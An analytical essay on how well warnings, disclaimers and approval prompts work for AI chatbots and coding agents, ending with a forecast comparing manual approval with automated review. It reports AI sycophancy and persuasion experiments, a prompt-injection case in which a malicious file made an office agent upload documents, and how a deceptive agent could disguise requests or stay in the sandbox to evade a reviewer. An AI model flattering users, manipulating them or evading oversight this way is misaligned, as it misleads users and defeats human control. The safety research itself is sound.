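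Some warning formats have the opposite of the intended effect. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found in an experiment that marking uncertainty on individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more often. Marking it on the relationships stated in an answer led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, perhaps because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

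People can get better at using an informative signal with exposure. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people saw an AI system's stated confidence and then learned whether its answer was right. Within 50 trials they became much better at interpreting the signal, even when the system was overconfident or underconfident. But users of a real chatbot often never find out that an answer was wrong, and feedback does not always help. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that a model that had been wrong in the last four trials persuaded people as often as one that had been right.

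### Warnings about flattery and persuasion

AI models tend to agree with users and flatter them, even when the users are wrong. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a banner could protect people from this. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real dispute from their lives with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. One group saw no banner, and another saw "This chatbot is AI, not human" throughout the conversation. A third group saw a stronger warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. A fourth saw the strongest warning, which added that this harms relationships and well-being.

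The plain AI banner had no detectable effect. The two stronger banners lowered trust in the chatbot, its perceived objectivity and people's willingness to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither clearly changed how strongly people believed they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends.

The contrast between perception and influence is less sharp than the title suggests. The strongest banner lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09 standard deviations, almost as much as it lowered perceived objectivity (0.11). The 95 per cent interval for the effect on belief runs from a reduction of 0.20 to an increase of 0.02. The team had decided beforehand that an effect of 0.15 would matter. The experiment cannot rule out that the strongest banner had an effect this large on belief, but it does rule out an effect this large on willingness to make amends.

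Orchinik and Rand (2026) found a much larger effect in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed political questions with a model instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short notice that people can prompt AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. Their attitudes changed 48 per cent less than those of people who saw no notice (95 per cent interval 37 to 60). Their general trust in AI did not fall significantly. Revealing which side the model would argue for made no detectable difference.

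### Why the results may differ

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 British adults in which participants talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved attitudes by 12.6 points out of 100 when there was no notice and by 13.1 points when there was a prominent AI label. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim, attitudes moved by only 6.3 points. At least 98 per cent of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave most of them no new information, whereas the instructions did. People who saw the instructions also argued back more.

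Plain AI banners fail because they tell users nothing new, but that doesn't explain why the stronger flattery banners did so little. The flattery banners described a tendency of the chatbot, while the persuasion notices raised the possibility of a hidden motive, which may make people more wary. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, and their banners didn't change that feeling. They also suggest that people may accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them.

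Resisting flattery also means giving up a pleasant belief, while most of Orchinik and Rand's participants could resist by keeping the opinion they already had. The British experiment provides little support for this explanation, because it found no evidence that the disclosure worked differently for people who already favoured the policy.

Part of the difference may come from measurement. Orchinik and Rand asked about attitudes before and after the conversation, which removes much of the variation between people. Ibrahim and colleagues asked about the dispute only afterwards, so a small effect was harder to detect. Researchers would have to test both kinds of warning in both kinds of conversation to separate these explanations.

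Each of these experiments lasted one conversation, so it measured only the start of the response curve. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that their disclosure may have less effect once people get used to it.

### Position and timing

Moving a disclaimer seems to make little difference, although the evidence is thin. For *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) collected 378 ratings from 52 people who read short passages about finance, health and AI. Some passages had no disclaimer, while others had one in small or bold type at the end or in a banner at the top. Average ratings of the disclaimer's influence ranged from 3.1 to 3.4 on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between positions. But the average was 3.1 even for passages with no disclaimer, so the question cannot have measured influence well. Todkar partly attributes the weak response to habituation, but did not test the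 effect of repetition.

Changing when the warning appears looks more promising. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser tool that detects manipulative tactics in a chatbot's answers, such as flattery or favouring a brand. People who saw a warning at the moment of the manipulation followed 53.7 per cent of the chatbot's slanted recommendations, compared with 71.7 per cent without the tool. But they reported no greater awareness of the manipulation, the reverse of the flattery result.

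That 18-point effect is probably an overestimate, because it comes from the best of four versions of the tool in a trial that split 150 people among five groups. The version that also required a written response reduced the figure only to 63.0 per cent, which was not significantly different from the result with no tool.

### Warnings in everyday use

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) studied triggered warnings in ordinary use for two weeks. The 45 participants, all frequent users of ChatGPT or Claude, were given a browser extension in which a second AI model checked every answer for problems such as invented facts, overconfidence and flattery. The extension hid the results in the first week and showed them in the second.

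Afterwards, 44 of the 45 users agreed that the tool had made them more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour changed little. They asked for a source, checked a claim with the chatbot or challenged it after 10.8 per cent of visible warnings, compared with 8.7 per cent of answers with hidden warnings in the first week. The difference was not statistically significant. They may also have checked answers elsewhere, which the extension could not record.

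The study shows little about whether the warnings' effect declines. Everyone had the hidden week first, so a change in users' tasks, or a growing sense of what the study was about, could have created or concealed an effect. Each person received about 24 distinct warnings in the second week, far fewer than the 150 in the earlier example. The researchers also paid up to $40 extra for rating at least 25 warnings, which gave people a reason to read them that ordinary users would not have.

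The extension also created a version of the implied truth effect. It displayed "No issues detected" under answers that passed the check, and some users took this to mean the answer was correct.

This reassurance can make a decline in response more costly. Suppose that without a tool, users check 10 per cent of answers, and that 70 per cent of checks on wrong answers reveal the error. Users then catch 7 per cent of errors. Now suppose a tool flags 60 per cent of errors. Users check 40 per cent of flagged answers, but only 5 per cent of the others, because they feel reassured. They catch

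0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.182,

or 18.2 per cent of errors, a gain of 11.2 points. If they later check only 20 per cent of flagged answers, they catch 9.8 per cent and the gain shrinks to 2.8 points. Halving the response has removed three-quarters of the benefit. If users checked fewer than about 13 per cent of flagged answers, they would catch fewer errors than they did without the tool.

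### Doubting, checking and relying

Awareness can rise without any change in behaviour because doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it are separate things. Someone may doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error. All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues classify in their review examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt. The 2026 trials have similar gaps:

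| Trial | Doubt | Checking | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Trust, perceived objectivity | No | Belief in being right, willingness to make amends |
| Orchinik and Rand | General trust in AI | No | Change in attitude |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Perceived manipulation | No | Change in attitude |
| Todkar | Trust in the passage | No | No |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Reported awareness, flagging | No | Recommendations followed |
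| Elangovan and colleagues | Awareness, perceived correctness | Survey answers, messages to the chatbot | No |

None of these trials tracked whether a warning made people doubt a claim, then check it, and then change how much they relied on it. Orchinik and Rand's participants, for example, may have examined the model's claims more carefully, or they may have discounted everything it wrote. Discounting everything would lead people to reject true and useful information along with false claims.

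Earlier research suggests this is a real risk. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 400-person experiment that tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some conditions, but they generally failed to help people accept good advice and reject bad advice. More specific help did better. Links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, and descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people find its errors.

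### When the provider drops the warning

A warning can also lose its effect because the provider stops showing it. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025 and counted the answers that explicitly said the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3 per cent for the 2022 model to 12.4 per cent for 2023 models, 7.5 per cent for 2024 models and 0.97 per cent for 2025 models. Even if every user who saw the disclaimer responded as strongly as in 2022, less than 4 per cent of its total effect would remain.

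The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the researchers used developer interfaces instead of the consumer apps. They also did not count advice to see a doctor, which remained common. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, sent 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97 per cent advised the patient to consult a professional, and the advice was stronger in more urgent cases. Because nearly every answer gave this advice, its presence gave patients little information, but its urgency could help them decide what to do.

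Disclaimer rates also vary greatly with the task. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found health disclaimers in 82.8 per cent of answers to text questions but 28 per cent of answers about images when it tested newer models on back pain. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 96.9 per cent of its answers about children's hip X-rays. The fall to under 1 per cent therefore applies to one kind of statement in answers to one set of questions.

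Sharma and colleagues could not establish why the disclaimers disappeared. In their tests with medical images, models that diagnosed more accurately gave fewer disclaimers, so developers may have seen less need for them. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests a commercial reason, that companies competing for users may drop disclaimers so that people trust and use their products more. A trial of how users respond to warnings cannot predict whether a company will drop them, so evaluators need to count how many answers still carry the warning at each model update.

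### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

A legal requirement can stop a provider from dropping a warning, but it may impose the warning on people who are harmed by it. New York and California require chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises a February 2026 critique of such rules by Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology.

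The researchers argue that people who become attached to a chatbot already know it is not human. Some confide in it for that reason, because they expect it not to judge them. An isolated person may feel more alone when reminded that their one source of support is not a person. The researchers warn that in the most extreme cases, reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

The experiments support the first part of this argument. Nearly all of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no effect on anything Ibrahim and colleagues measured. But neither experiment involved long relationships with a companion chatbot.

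The evidence of harm is much weaker. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), one user of a companion chatbot described feeling sad that they had only an AI to confide in. That fits the concern, but it is one person's account, not a test of reminders. Michigan State University (2026) reports that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to study the wording of reminders and their effect on emotional dependence. Such studies would have to report results for isolated users separately, because an average effect near zero could hide serious harm to a small group.

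### What a longer trial should measure

A trial of triggered warnings should last until each person has seen about 150 of them, which would take 60 days at the rate in the first table. It should include people who never get warnings, because habits change even without them. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves. The share who used AI for difficult problems rose from 50 to 74 per cent, while confidence in checking the answers fell from 85.7 to 68.1 per cent. Without a comparison group, an analyst could mistake such a trend for warnings losing their effect. Staggered start dates would also let analysts compare people new to the warnings with people used to them on the same day.

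To see whether warnings improve judgement, researchers can insert some answers they know are right or wrong, with participants' general consent and only on harmless topics. For each one, they should record whether the user opened a source or searched elsewhere, found any error, and followed the answer in the final decision. They should ask about doubt after only a small random sample of answers, because the question itself acts as a warning.

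As with content labels, the main result should be how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, measured here as the share of wrong answers users reject minus the share of right answers they reject. A warning that raises both shares by 20 percentage points leaves the difference unchanged. Researchers should also report results separately for answers with and without a warning, to detect false reassurance.

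A trial of reminders that a chatbot is not human should measure different outcomes, namely loneliness, distress and time spent with other people. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) offers a model. It randomly assigned people to talk to the companion chatbot Replika or do another activity for three weeks, and studied the effects on their social health and relationships. A reminder trial could randomise how often the reminders appear and whether they pause during emotional conversations. It should stop early if distress rises among people who were isolated at the start.

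## A worked forecast: approval prompts in AI agents

A user who sees an uncertainty warning still decides what to do with the answer, but a coding agent acts directly on the user's computer. It edits files, runs commands and sends data over the network. An approval prompt pauses the agent before such an action, shows the user the command and asks for permission.

An approval prompt prevents harm only if the user recognises a dangerous command among many harmless ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could originally read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. A developer could face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day.

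### What users catch and what they switch off

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the most direct test of these prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

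In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of prompts, but only 61 per cent of the plans an agent presents for a task.

Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Some rules are very broad. A rule that allows every command starting with "python", for example, lets the agent run any Python program it writes. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allow any shell command and another 43 per cent have a rule that is nearly as broad, but does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. About 48 per cent of users have such broad rules in the first case, and about 24 per cent in the second.

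Experienced users are less likely to use approval prompts. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the work the agent does after one instruction), compared with 5 per cent for newer users.

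Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. It also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). The interruption rate is therefore a poor measure of how many dangerous commands users stop. A command that deletes files may also finish before anyone can react.

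### A central forecast

The effect to forecast is the share of dangerous commands that prompts stop.

1. **Pilot result.** A trial with short sessions would find that people stop about 17 per cent.
2. **Repeated exposure.** Assume that 70 per cent of dangerous commands come after the first 50 prompts of a session, when people stop about 5 per cent. The average is then 0.30 × 17 + 0.70 × 5 = 8.6 per cent.
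3. **Sessions without prompts.** Assume that dangerous commands are as common in the quarter of sessions that bypass prompts as in the others. Prompts then stop 0.75 × 8.6 ≈ 6.5 per cent of all dangerous commands.

Out of 1,000 dangerous commands, prompts would stop about 65, compared with 170 in the pilot. The remaining share is 38 per cent.

The assumption that 70 per cent of prompts come after the 50th in a session is probably too high. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that a typical one has about four turns of around ten actions each, or about 40 actions in total. Some of those need no approval, so a typical session never reaches 50 prompts. Long sessions still account for a large share of all prompts. If nine sessions have 20 prompts each and one has 200, then 150 of the 380 prompts, or 39 per cent, come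 after the 50th in a session. The long session would need nearly 600 prompts to raise that share to 70 per cent.

Dangerous commands may be more common in long sessions, where agents do harder tasks, but nobody appears to have published data on this. If just 39 per cent of dangerous commands came late, the forecast would rise from 6.5 to 9.2 per cent.

The third step leaves out the dangerous commands that people stop by watching the agent. If they stopped 5 per cent of these commands in sessions without prompts, the total would rise by only 1.25 percentage points.

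### Problems with the evidence

The testers were working on code that was not theirs and had nothing to lose from a mistake. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, gives little support for the idea that developers would look harder at a command that could delete their own company's database. In the survey, 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported doing so more often than the others for six of the seven types of action. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were also less careful, perhaps because heavy users both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

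The study may even have made people more alert than usual. The testers knew they were under evaluation, and every session contained a dangerous command, which is probably far more than a developer normally sees. People catch more when danger is common. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each made 12 approval decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Those who saw a conventional prompt refused 45 per cent of the unsafe requests, about three times the rate in Anthropic's study, although they had nothing at stake either. The volunteers also knew their task was to review requests, so the frequency of danger does not fully explain the difference.

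The fall from 17 to 5 per cent may partly reflect a different mix of people. Testers who click quickly may get through more prompts, so they would make up a larger share of those who see the dangerous command late. Suppose careful testers always catch 25 per cent of dangerous commands and hurried ones always catch 5 per cent. If 60 per cent of those tested early are careful and everyone tested late is hurried, the catch rate falls from 17 to 5 per cent even though nobody's attention has declined. To rule this out, the vendor would have to assign the position of the dangerous command at random and check that the same number of testers reached each position.

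The 97 per cent approval rate, like a high override rate for clinical alerts, is weak evidence of inattention, because most of the approvals may be correct. People may also reject plans more often than commands because plans involve choices they have opinions about, while most commands are routine. The planted command is better evidence because it has a known right answer. Late in a session, testers refused it about 5 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than ordinary users refuse commands in general (3 per cent).

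Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish these results, because it was announcing that auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions, would replace prompts as the default. OpenAI makes a similar case against prompts, but it has a similar interest because it offers a similar replacement. The survey and the volunteer experiment, both by university researchers, also suggest that people approve too much, though neither tested the decline within a session. The independent developer Simon Willison accepted that constant prompts fail, but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks (Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

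### The range, and the assumption that matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values. All the ranges are assumptions.

| Input | Central value | Range | Dangerous commands stopped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands that come late | 70% | 20 to 80% | 11.0 to 5.6 |
| Dangerous commands that reach a prompt | 75% | 40 to 90% | 3.4 to 7.7 |
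| Real users' catch rate, compared with the testers' | 1 | 0.5 to 3 | 3.2 to 19.4 |

The low end of the second range allows for broad rules. If 48 per cent of users have a broad rule, and they bypass prompts as often as other users do, only 0.75 × 0.52 = 39 per cent of dangerous commands reach a prompt. The high end allows for people bypassing prompts mainly in disposable test environments, where an agent can do little damage. The upper limit in the third row is close to the ratio between the volunteers' catch rate and the testers'.

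If every input were at its worst value, prompts would stop 1.5 per cent of dangerous commands, and if every input were at its best, they would stop 39 per cent. The three errors are unlikely to all be that extreme in the same direction. If they are independent, combining them roughly gives a range of about 2.5 to 22 per cent.

The catch rate of real users matters most for this forecast, but it would matter much less for the remaining share, because developers with more at stake would probably catch more dangerous commands both early and late. If the early and late catch rates changed by the same factor, so would a corrected pilot figure, and the remaining share would still be 38 per cent. That share depends mainly on when dangerous commands occur and how many reach a prompt. It ranges from 17 to 77 per cent when both are set to the ends of their ranges.

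A company could measure the catch rate, the most important input, by planting harmless test commands in the sessions of real users who have agreed to it, as hospitals can do with test alerts. One test a month would be enough, and it wouldn't lead users to think dangerous commands are common.

### Fewer prompts

The simplest remedy for approval fatigue is to ask less often. This fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The company added a sandbox, a boundary enforced by the operating system. Inside it, the agent can read files and change those in its own workspace without asking, but has no network access by default. The sandbox cut prompts by 84 per cent.

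In a session with 100 prompts, half come early and half late, so at the testers' rates people would stop an average of 11 per cent of dangerous commands. Cutting prompts by 84 per cent would leave 16, all of them early, and people would stop 17 per cent. The sandbox also blocks some actions whether or not anyone is paying attention, which probably matters more than the extra 6 percentage points.

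The gain in attention would disappear if sessions grew about six times as long, because users would again see 100 prompts. The boundary can also weaken as people add exceptions, and even a necessary exception can be dangerous. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's own servers. A security researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account through that permitted connection. Anthropic has since fixed the vulnerability.

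### Prompts only for risky actions

A filter can let routine actions through and ask the user only about suspicious ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives error rates for its two-stage reviewer, which can be used to estimate how many of these prompts would be justified. The fast first stage flagged 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Adding a slower second check of the flagged actions cut the share of ordinary actions stopped to 0.4 per cent but raised the share of real cases missed to 17 per cent.

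Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, and the user gets a prompt for each action the filter flags:

| Filter | Dangerous actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Prompts that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 9.3 | 849 | 1 |
| Both stages | 8.3 | 40 | 17 |

With both stages, a user would see 48 prompts per 10,000 actions, and about one in six would involve a real danger. That gives people a much better reason to read them. But the combination stops a dangerous command only if the filter flags it and the user refuses it. The filter flags 83 per cent of dangerous commands, so if users refuse only 17 per cent of those they see, the two stages together stop 0.83 × 0.17, or about 14 per cent.

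The prompts also need to show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of 290 reported incidents of agents damaging or mishandling files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

Hossain and colleagues designed a prompt that repeats the user's original instructions, shows where a file came from and states the combined effect of the agent's steps. Suppose a user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A conventional prompt shows a report going to an approved recipient, while the new one shows that the report contains the raw invoices. Volunteers approved 24 per cent of unsafe requests with the new prompt and 55 per cent with the conventional one. The rate was 32.5 per cent with a plain log of the same facts, so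 most of the improvement came from the extra information. The difference between the log and the new prompt could be due to chance.

The better prompt took a median of 33 seconds per decision instead of 16. Over 100 prompts, that would add almost half an hour, so this prompt suits a system that rarely asks for approval. If users refused 76 per cent of the dangerous commands they were shown, as the volunteers did, the filter and the prompt together would stop 0.83 × 0.76 = 63 per cent of all dangerous commands.

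That figure is likely to fall after rollout. Each volunteer made only 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, and the design was new to them. Users would see it for months, mostly on harmless actions. Safer agents would make the problem worse. If agents attempted half as many dangerous actions and the filter stayed the same, the share of prompts that flagged a dangerous action would fall from 17 to 9 per cent. Users would then have less reason to read each prompt, although there would also be less harm to prevent.

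### Automated review

Auto mode removes most of the dependence on the user's attention. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, or 89 per cent, and its performance did not decline in longer sessions. Adding a typical user's approval would have helped little, since the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed.

The 89 per cent comes from commands that Anthropic chose to be clearly dangerous, and real cases can be less clear. In March, Anthropic reported that the system missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 10 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses the company examined, the system had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic warned that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of changes to important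 infrastructure, and in its August announcement it still advised users to review such changes themselves.

Evidence from real use favours auto mode, but it is weaker than evidence from a trial. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, serious harm that the user did not explicitly request occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different tasks and habits. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show how common serious harm was in all sessions.

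In one outside test, none of 720 attempts to hijack recent Claude models through hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent of attacks on the same models succeeded without it, so the test could not show how much protection auto mode added. Willison describes an attack that might still work, in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to run a second package that steals data.

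An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but it can still become less effective after rollout because developers may loosen it after complaints, as with refusals. The second stage of Anthropic's system already misses more dangers in exchange for fewer false alarms. OpenAI accepted a similar tradeoff in its automated code reviewer because users bypass a defence that is slow or raises too many false alarms.

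Users may also give the agent more freedom because they trust the reviewer. On the central forecast, prompts let through 93.5 per cent of dangerous commands. A reviewer that misses 17 per cent lets through less than a fifth as many. If users then gave agents enough extra work that the agents attempted 5.5 times as many dangerous commands, total harm would be as high as before, although harm per task would be lower. Such an increase is possible because the main attraction of automated review is that agents can run for hours. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that sessions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stop for human approval about 200 times less often with automated review.

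Workarounds also matter more after universal deployment, as they do for refusals, because every copy of the same reviewer has the same weaknesses, while different people make different mistakes. Updates can repair some of these weaknesses. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shared successful attacks with Anthropic, changes to auto mode cut its miss rate on Apollo's tests from 12 to 7 per cent. Updates may help less against an agent that hides its intentions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such an agent could make a harmful request look harmless, or stay inside the sandbox, where their reviewer does not check its actions.

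Claude Code falls back to manual approval after auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. By then, users may have had little recent practice judging commands. These prompts should be warranted more often than ordinary ones, but a trial of auto mode needs to measure how people handle them after months of rarely seeing any.

The rollout could have provided that evidence if Anthropic had introduced auto mode to customers in random order. Anthropic could then have compared serious harm per session and per completed task with and without auto mode. Instead, it made auto mode the default for individual and small-team plans in August 2026, while large companies had to opt in. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions and the code editor VS Code. Because the order depended on the customer's plan, the early and late groups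 contain different kinds of users.
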